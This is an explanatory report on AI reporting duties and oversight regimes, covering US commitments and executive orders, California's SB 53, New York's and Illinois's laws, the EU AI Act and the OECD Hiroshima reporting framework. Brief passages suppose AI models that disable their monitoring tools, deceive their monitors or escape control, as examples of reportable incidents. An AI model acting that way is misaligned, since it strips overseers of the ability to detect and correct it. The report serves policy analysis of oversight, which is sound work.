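# Reporting duties and oversight boards for AI developers

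## The parts of a reporting and oversight regime

A reporting and oversight regime for artificial intelligence is a set of rules under which developers, the companies that train AI models, give outsiders information about their work, and other people check that information and act on it. Some of the rules are laws, and others are promises that companies have made to a government or to the public. They do not cover the much larger number of firms that only use AI models. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them.

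### What outsiders do not know

A developer knows what went into a model, which safety tests it failed, who can access its files, and what the company plans to train next, while outsiders know roughly what the developer has chosen to publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "information deficit" between industry and government. It gives the example of early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that chatbots run on. Aviation regulators, by comparison, have the authority to make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

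Users, insurers and investors also lack the information to judge a published test result. It rarely comes with the precise conditions of the test, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

Outsiders may not know to ask about a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a model's computing power, abilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but has no authority to demand those facts until it has done so. New York's law partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register with the state.

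If developers published everything, some of the details would help a thief or an attacker, and many would mean little to anyone but a specialist. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a compromise of high-level public statements, redacted reports and secure audits. Any such compromise needs people who see more than the public sees and whom the public has reason to believe, and most parts of a regime exist to provide them.

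### Five steps from norm to consequence

In a reporting and oversight regime, someone writes down a norm and the developer reports on how well it meets that norm. Someone else then checks the report, a board judges the result, and a consequence follows.

Tarn, an invented developer, is about to release a model. The norm is that no developer may release a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. The written rule is narrower and requires the developer to give two groups of novices a harmless laboratory-planning task, with one group using the model and the other using ordinary web search. If the group using the model scores more than ten points higher out of a hundred, the model needs extra safeguards before release.

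Tarn runs the test and reports a gap of four points. An auditor asks for the records and finds that the novices used a version of the model that refused about half their questions. The auditor repeats the test with the refusals switched off and finds a gap of thirteen points. Tarn objects that no customer will ever get that version. The auditor answers that users tend to find ways around refusals soon after a release.

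The parties now agree on the facts, but they still dispute whether the norm concerns what the model can do or what it will usually agree to do. Somebody has to decide, and in this example an oversight board rules that the norm concerns what the model can do, so Tarn needs the safeguards. Tarn then holds the model back for six weeks to build them, because a regulator would otherwise fine it more than six weeks of sales are worth.

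Each step depends on the others. Without the auditor, the figure of four points would go unchallenged. Without a written threshold, there would be no set standard for judging the figure of thirteen, and without a fine, Tarn could ignore the board's views and release the model on Tuesday.

Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit serious risks from their models, already contain norms of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their typical form as an if-then commitment: if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use such weapons, the developer will add security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off their early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossed threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards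 as a precaution. So the first step can change conduct even when the developer writes the norm, reports on its own compliance and judges it. But the developer can also change the norm. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board complains that Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its framework's central pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safety mechanisms in place.

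### Reports and audits

A reporting duty is a legal obligation or a promise to give specified information to the public or an overseer at set times or after set events. For example, a developer might have to submit a summary of risks every quarter and an incident report after something harmful or dangerous happens. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers also report near misses. They note that the best-known public collection of reports, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

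The contents of a report should depend on who receives it. Kolt and colleagues propose that details of current and upcoming training runs go only to government, while information about risks, harms and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to rival developers that contribute their own reports. They concede that the line is hard to draw. For example, a new technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model worth buying.

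An audit is an examination of a developer's claims or practices, against stated criteria, by someone outside the team responsible for them, so a company's internal auditors can carry one out. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, who both verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. The Tarn case shows why the evaluation matters. Tarn's claim of a four-point gap was true of the version it had tested, so an auditor who only verified the claim would have passed the model.

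### Four kinds of board

An oversight board is a standing group that reviews a developer's conduct and can advise the developer, publish findings or make binding decisions. It differs from the board of directors, which legally governs a company and appoints its chief executive, although directors can form an oversight board from among themselves. Nearly every oversight board is described as independent, but a quicker first test is who appoints its members, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Access to information also matters, and less independent boards tend to have more of it because insiders usually see the most.

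| Kind of board | Who usually appoints | Who usually pays | Who can usually dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of directors | The board of directors, from its own members | The developer | The board of directors |
| A company's outside advisers | The developer | The developer | The developer, often by not renewing a term |
| Industry body | The member companies | The member companies, through dues | The member companies |
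| Public body | A government or legislature | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The government, within limits that the law sets |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors, and its decisions are not public, as the essay in Just Security observes. Some developers disclose less. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve such documents, Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Among industry bodies, the obvious candidate for an oversight role is the Frontier Model Forum, through which large developers share information about threats and safeguards. But sharing information with a rival is not the same as judging it, and companies that do the same things have a reason to go easy on one another.

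The table leaves out a board's power to act on its conclusions, which varies separately from its independence. Meta chose many of the first members of its Oversight Board and remains its sole funder, yet the board's rulings on individual cases bind the company. A public body may only be able to give advice. Kolt and colleagues list independence as one of four things that a government recipient of reports needs, along with the security to keep secrets, the technical competence to understand the reports, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Boards seem to need the same four things.

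### How oversight could prevent harm

Kolt and colleagues name three goals of reporting: wider awareness of risks, better safety practice in the industry, and a clearer view for regulators. Handing over a document does not by itself make anyone safer, but three ways in which a regime could prevent harm underlie these goals.

Deterrence works before anything has gone wrong. A developer that expects others to read and check its test results has less reason to rush the tests. For deterrence to work, the chance of getting caught taking a shortcut, multiplied by what the developer would then lose, has to exceed what the developer would gain from it. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on the later steps of the chain, since a report that nobody checks barely raises the chance of getting caught.

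Early correction fixes existing faults before they cause harm. For example, the auditor finds the flaw in Tarn's test and Tarn fixes its safeguards, or a rival reads Tarn's report of a near miss and looks for the same weakness in its own model. Speed matters most here, because even a perfect audit leaves faults uncorrected for two months if it arrives two months after release.

Learning by regulators takes longer. Officials who have read several years of reports know which risks are growing, what standards would be reasonable and what expertise they need to hire. This learning can happen without penalties, which may even hinder it, because a company that expects a fine for every fault it admits will probably admit fewer. A reporting duty that works well for deterrence may therefore work badly for learning, and vice versa.

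The case for all three rests mainly on argument and on analogy with aviation, finance and healthcare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the new legal requirements were too recent for anyone to assess in detail how they affect risk management or outcomes.

### From promises to law

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to conduct internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The sixth commitment was to report on each significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on society and the results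 of adversarial testing. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Some of the commitments provided for outside oversight, but they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House described the promises as a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

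*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

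A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and only the sixth commitment obliged anyone to publish. A company with excellent security would score zero for it if it published nothing on the subject. Some of the signatories also largely do not develop models and had few weights to protect. The scores are therefore better evidence about the design of the commitments than about the conduct of the companies. Two years on, outsiders still could not tell whether a company had broken a commitment or kept it without publicising it. Wang and colleagues consider this a design flaw, because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. The scheme had only norms, many of them vague, and a partial reporting duty.

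President Biden made reporting compulsory with Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful models to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis" (Federal Register, 2023): their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model weights and how securely, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

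The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers would notify the department every quarter of relevant work under way or planned for the next six months, and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The department would keep the answers confidential.

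The order required reporting, which the commitments had left optional, but it still fell short on some of the five steps. The public would not see the reports. Section 4.2 also set no level of danger at which a developer had to stop, so officials would have had test results but no threshold to judge them against. The order provided for a public board, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security and the operators of critical infrastructure, but gave it no role in judging developers' reports.

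President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the quarterly reporting system was still a proposal. The White House confirmed the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, but a statute is harder to undo. The binding rules now come from legislatures, mainly through the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

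Federal policy has meanwhile returned to voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. The administration did not publish the resulting framework. A person familiar with the briefing on it told Fortune that the key terms for deciding which models it covers had no clear definition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In September six companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors and an independent committee of directors. Trump described the accord as morally binding, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants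 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

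## Turning societal norms into standards that can be checked

The White House accord of September 2026 began as a set of broad responsibilities and now has deadlines. The administration's AI task force expects the companies to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. An inspector could check on 1 January whether a company has a safety team, which nobody could do with a promise to behave responsibly. But a company can meet the deadline with a team that its managers ignore. Turning a norm into a checkable standard nearly always loses some of the norm's intent in this way.

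### From norm to evidence

Most people would agree that a company should not abandon a user who tells its chatbot that they want to die. This norm alone gives the company little guidance and an inspector nothing to measure. To make it checkable, someone has to turn it into a principle, then an indicator, then a threshold, and decide what evidence to accept.

A principle states what the company should do, for example that its chatbot should direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This is clearer than the norm but narrower, because a chatbot would still follow the principle if it agreed with a user's despair for three weeks and then displayed a hotline number.

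An indicator is something an observer can count or measure, such as how many times a chatbot displayed a hotline number. This count does not measure whether the user called or whether the message came in time.

A threshold separates acceptable values of the indicator from unacceptable ones. For example, a rule might require referrals for at least 90% of users in crisis. This settles arguments about compliance, but a company at 89% fails while one at 91% passes, even though their results are nearly the same, and the company at 91% has little reason to improve.

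The evidence might be the company's message log, which can show that the hotline number appeared on a screen if the logging worked and the company kept the records. An outsider without access to the log can only rely on what the company reports.

Researchers who score companies from public documents have to replace broad norms with narrower criteria that those documents can show. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* tries to measure whether a company has a strong "speak-up culture" by looking for an established whistleblower mechanism. It gives Microsoft 75% because Microsoft's own framework promises staff anonymity and protection from retaliation. The score may well be fair, but that passage can't show whether anyone has used the channel or what happened to them afterwards. Wang and colleagues had to turn a pledge to advance AI safety research into a yes-or-no question about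 whether a company produces such research or tools, which doesn't measure how much it produces.

### Counting crisis referrals

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, turns the norm about responding to suicidal users into an indicator, the number of referrals to crisis services, but sets no threshold for it. Since January 2026, the law has required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user, to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes these referrals. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year and describing their protocols. The office publishes the data. The law calls for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't name any.

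Suppose that an operator has 10 million users and that 0.15% of them, or 15,000 people, are in crisis during the year. The percentage is borrowed from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot refers each person it detects exactly once, the operator's report could come out in several ways:

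| Situation | Users in crisis | Share detected | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15,000 | 60% | 9,000 |
| Better detection | 15,000 | 90% | 13,500 |
| More users in crisis | 22,500 | 60% | 13,500 |

A reported figure of 13,500 could mean that better detection let the operator reach 4,500 people it would otherwise have missed. It could also mean that the chatbot made lonely users lonelier, so that the number of people in crisis rose by half and the operator missed 9,000 of them.

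False alarms make the count even harder to interpret. If the chatbot at the starting point also wrongly refers 1% of users who are not in crisis, it makes 99,850 extra referrals, about eleven times the number of genuine ones.

Dividing the count by the number of users in crisis gives the detection rate, which distinguishes the good year from the bad one. New York City's law on hiring algorithms similarly requires selection rates, not just the number of people selected. For SB 243 the denominator is harder to find, because the operator does not know about the people its chatbot missed. It would have to ask clinicians to read the conversations of a random sample of users. A sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 15 in crisis, and if the chatbot had detected nine of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. A sample of 100,000 would narrow the range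 to about 52% to 68%, but strangers would have to read the private conversations of 100,000 people. SB 243 also limits the report to the items it lists, which do not include the number of users in crisis.

An indicator becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or punished for its value, which is known as Goodhart's law. If officials praised operators for high referral counts, an operator could display the hotline number to everyone who mentioned a bad day. If newspapers treated high counts as a scandal, the operator could narrow its definition of a crisis. Both are easier than improving detection. A detection rate is harder to manipulate, but an operator could still raise it by counting only users who state a plan outright, since they are the easiest to detect. Publishing a second indicator helps if the trick that improves the first would make the second worse. For example, an operator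 that shows everyone the hotline number has a detection rate of 100%, but the share of its referrals that go to people in crisis is close to zero.

In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Researchers later found that some services had recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. Response times also seem to have really improved, so a target can be better than none even when some services game it.

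### Where the norms come from

Norms for AI developers come mainly from the developers' own policies, international human rights law, codes agreed between governments, and statutes.

A developer's own policies are often the most specific, because the developer knows its tests and can name a score that triggers a response. Safety frameworks, which SB 53 now requires from large developers, are the main example. But a company that writes its own norms also chooses which risks to mention. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies with a list of 24 AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they are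 not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it. Even with these limits, the documents are a poor guide to what the industry's critics worry about.

Human rights law supplies norms that the company did not write. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should identify the harms it may cause to people's rights, act on what it finds, track the results with indicators and communicate what it has done. A company that cannot address everything at once should start with the most severe harms, judging severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. The principles also call for consultation with the people affected and a way for them to complain.

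The Guiding Principles are not legally binding, and they contain no thresholds. Rights also conflict. A chatbot that scans every conversation for signs of crisis protects life but reduces users' privacy. The method in human rights law for resolving such conflicts is to ask whether a restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Meta's Oversight Board uses this method to judge the company's content decisions, so it can produce rulings. But applying it requires judgment, and two competent people may disagree.

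A statute can set a numerical standard, apply it to companies that would not adopt it voluntarily and penalise those that miss it. But statutes are hard to correct. If the referral count proves misleading, California's legislature will have to amend SB 243, whereas a company could quickly revise its own indicator. Codes agreed between governments are easier to revise than statutes and apply across borders, but they usually depend on companies agreeing to take part.

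### The Hiroshima Process reports

The best-developed intergovernmental code is a voluntary code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. It lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying risks and reporting publicly. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it in February 2025.

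Participating organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects ranging from risk evaluation and security to labelling AI-generated content. They can answer at any length, about one model or the whole company. The OECD publishes the answers but does not certify them. It has stressed that a listing is not an endorsement, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes.

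Twenty-four organisations had filed reports by late November 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, and three had fewer than ten employees. The OECD's own review, summarised in a press release (OECD, 2025), was favourable. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks.

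Bogen and colleagues also saw value in the exercise, partly because filling in the form made companies clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps. But the researchers found the answers high-level and hard to verify. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on a model, and ten mixed the two, so readers could not easily compare the reports. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and linked to their own policy documents, which they can change after filing.

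The form caused part of the problem. Many of its questions covered only whether an organisation did something, not how or how well. In effect, the indicator was the existence of a practice, there was no threshold, and the evidence was the organisation's own statement. A company that ran one weak test a year could truthfully answer that it tests its models for dangerous abilities.

More demanding questions might drive participants away. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the filers, some objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Companies with weak practices have a clear reason to object, but scoring could also penalize honest companies for admitting gaps. Because the scheme is voluntary, it has to keep both kinds of company willing to file.

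The OECD prioritised wider participation when it revised the form in mid-2026. According to OECD (2026), version 2.0 is simpler and is also open to companies that deploy AI without developing it, and more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it. Saeri and colleagues point out that it still has no question about which risks a company faces. They call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", and suggest that companies state their risks and match each one to the measures that address it. Readers could then at least see which risks had no measures listed.

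### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, published on 4 December 2026, are less specific than the Hiroshima code. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then facilitated confidential talks on the text. The ten principles hold, for example, that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that power should not be unaccountable, and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".

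The Dumfries House Principles on AI commit companies to very little that anyone could check. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. It says that participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but lists no signatories. LaCasse calls several of the companies signatories, but says it is unclear how binding the principles are. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, and no body checks whether companies follow them.

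Some of the practical implications listed under the principles are more concrete. One, as Thesis9 reports, is that anyone facing a high-stakes decision involving AI, for example in health, justice, education or security, should be able to appeal to a human. A regulator could turn this into an indicator, such as the share of those decisions that a person can appeal, and collect evidence by submitting test appeals. It would also want to know how often appeals succeed, since a company could score perfectly on the first indicator even if its reviewers upheld every AI decision. According to Thesis9, the principles are valuable because they give campaigners and regulators something to quote when a company falls short. That seems right, although a company accused of acting imprudently at the frontier can always dispute the accusation.

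### Whose norms count

Vague principles attract wide agreement partly because they leave the hard choices to whoever writes the indicators, and those choices depend on who takes part. *The Gender Code* (2025) observes that neither the Hiroshima guiding principles nor the code of conduct explicitly mentions gender, but argues that their general duties to identify and reduce risks could still cover harms to women. They could, but no reporting question is about such harms, so a company can complete its report without considering them.

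Experts and companies also have different priorities. In a separate survey by Saeri and colleagues, the risks that 272 specialists in AI risk rated as having the most severe expected harm included the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI and races to deploy it at the expense of safety. Almost none of the 200 companies acknowledged either risk. Companies have an interest in not describing their own power as a hazard, so their silence is weak evidence about whether the specialists are right. However, the specialists were not elected to decide which risks society should prioritize.

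The disagreement is partly about what gives a norm authority. Those who favour human rights law argue that some protections should not depend on where a user lives or what the majority there thinks. Others reply that communities should decide for themselves how to balance, say, free expression against protection from insult, and that a global standard written in Geneva or California takes that decision away from them. Even an indicator that seems uncontroversial, such as referrals for users at risk of suicide, can run into this problem. Attempted suicide is still a crime in some countries, so a referral that protects a user in California could expose a user in one of those countries to the police. A global target for referrals would still count that referral as a success.

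Consulting affected people, as the Guiding Principles recommend, would catch some of these errors. Consultation works better for finding harms the drafters overlooked than for settling conflicts between groups that understand each other but want different things. Those conflicts usually go to legislatures.

### The constitutional limit in the United States

American legislatures have less freedom than most to settle such conflicts through reporting duties, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how they moderated each category. X Corp.,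 which owns the social network X, sued over the law.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024), the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the category reports probably violated the First Amendment. California had defended them as ordinary commercial disclosures, but the court disagreed because a company cannot explain what it counts as hate speech or disinformation without taking a position on a contested political question. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The reports failed that test because California could have required less, for example by asking only whether a company moderated certain categories. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the category reports, but the duty to post terms of service remained in force.

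The decision does not rule out requiring safety reports from AI developers. Courts are more lenient towards duties to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The number of crisis referrals, the score on a weapons test and the date of a security breach look much more like such facts than like opinions about disinformation.

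It is less clear how courts would treat required risk assessments. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a month before the *X Corp.* ruling, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking California's requirement that companies assess whether their online services could expose children to harmful content. The companies would have had to give an opinion on which speech was harmful and plan how to reduce the risk. A duty to report whether a chatbot spreads misinformation or is politically biased would probably face the same objection. A duty to estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon also requires an opinion, but about a physical danger, and neither case settles how a court should treat it. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal courts in California but not in New York, so challenges to the two states' AI laws could end differently.

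A legislature can reduce the legal risk by asking developers to publish the norms they have adopted and report how they apply them. SB 53 largely treats safety frameworks this way. The state does not have to prescribe a position on a contested question, but developers choose the standards used to judge them.

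## What developers must report, to whom and when

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers that write their own standards to report on them. New York and Illinois have copied most of its text. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois will not require safety frameworks or audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

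### Who has to report

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. If Tarn, the invented developer, uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Tarn is therefore a frontier developer, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

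Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents. But the law's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no civil penalty under that clause. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but no product yet would count as a smaller developer.

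New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three laws. The EU has no revenue test for its strictest duties, and its computing threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

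All three states limit their laws to catastrophic risk, which means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Sixty deaths linked to sixty separate chatbot conversations would therefore not count. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The EU's list of systemic risks is somewhat wider and includes harmful manipulation.

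### Before release

California does not require a developer to tell the state that it is training a model. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their names, offices and, for private companies, anyone who owns 5% or more. Officials will then know which companies to watch, but not which models are coming. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will, so the Commission can learn about a model before training ends.

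The main duty before release is the safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Because a developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, the framework has some force, but companies also have an incentive to promise little.

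Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so the text appears to let a developer relax a safeguard, release a model under the relaxed rule and explain the decision almost a month later.

The EU's equivalent is in the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories finalise their framework at least two weeks before release and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

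### At release

In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, satisfies the duty if it contains all the required information.

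A summary of results can leave out most of what a reader would need to judge them. When Tarn reported a gap of four points between its two groups of novices, it could have summarised the test accurately without mentioning that the model refused half the questions. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Illinois also requires developers to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives verification as the purpose.

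Under the EU code, the developer gives the AI Office a detailed model report by the time of release. The report covers the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. If the developer is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish. The public gets a summary of the report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Act separately requires the developer to publish a summary of the model's training data and to keep technical documents that officials can request.

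California and the EU made opposite choices about who should see the most. California's public can read nearly everything the state receives about a new release, but the developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 gives no official a routine right to read that original. The EU's AI Office receives the whole report, while the public may see very little of it.

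### On a schedule

Under SB 53, a company never has to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Such a risk might arise, for example, if a model that writes a company's software learned to disable the tools that monitor it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the secure portal where developers file the summaries.

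The default interval is three months, but a Californian developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. In Illinois, the state agency has to agree to a different schedule. The duty covers only assessments the developer has carried out, so a company that assessed nothing during a quarter would seem to have nothing to send. It could not skip such assessments forever, because it has to follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks.

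The quarterly summaries that developers send to California are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot find out how much a company reported. New York and Illinois will also collect confidential quarterly summaries. Under the EU code, developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, or sooner if something important changes.

### After an incident

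Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The short report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

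New York will allow 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and so will Illinois. The states also start counting at different points. Suppose that Tarn's engineers notice strange logs on 1 March 2027, have good reason to believe by 3 March that a model deceived its monitors in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and confirm it on 20 March. New York and Illinois count from reasonable belief, so Tarn must report by 6 March. California counts its 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 does not define. If Tarn discovered it on 3 March, the deadline is 18 March, but if discovery means confirmation, the deadline is 4 April.

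The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The three states require developers to report theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer, the developer must report it even without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU code gives developers five days to report the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

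From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The office is expected to publish the report, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Few companies meet the thresholds, so officials may have trouble describing an unusual incident without revealing which company's model was involved.

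The table sets out the main duties. Those in New York and Illinois begin in 2027 or, for the Illinois frameworks, in 2028.

| Trigger | What the developer reports | Recipient | Deadline | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating as a large developer (New York, Illinois) | Names, offices and major owners | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency | Renewal every two years in New York, every year in Illinois | Illinois publishes a list of filers |
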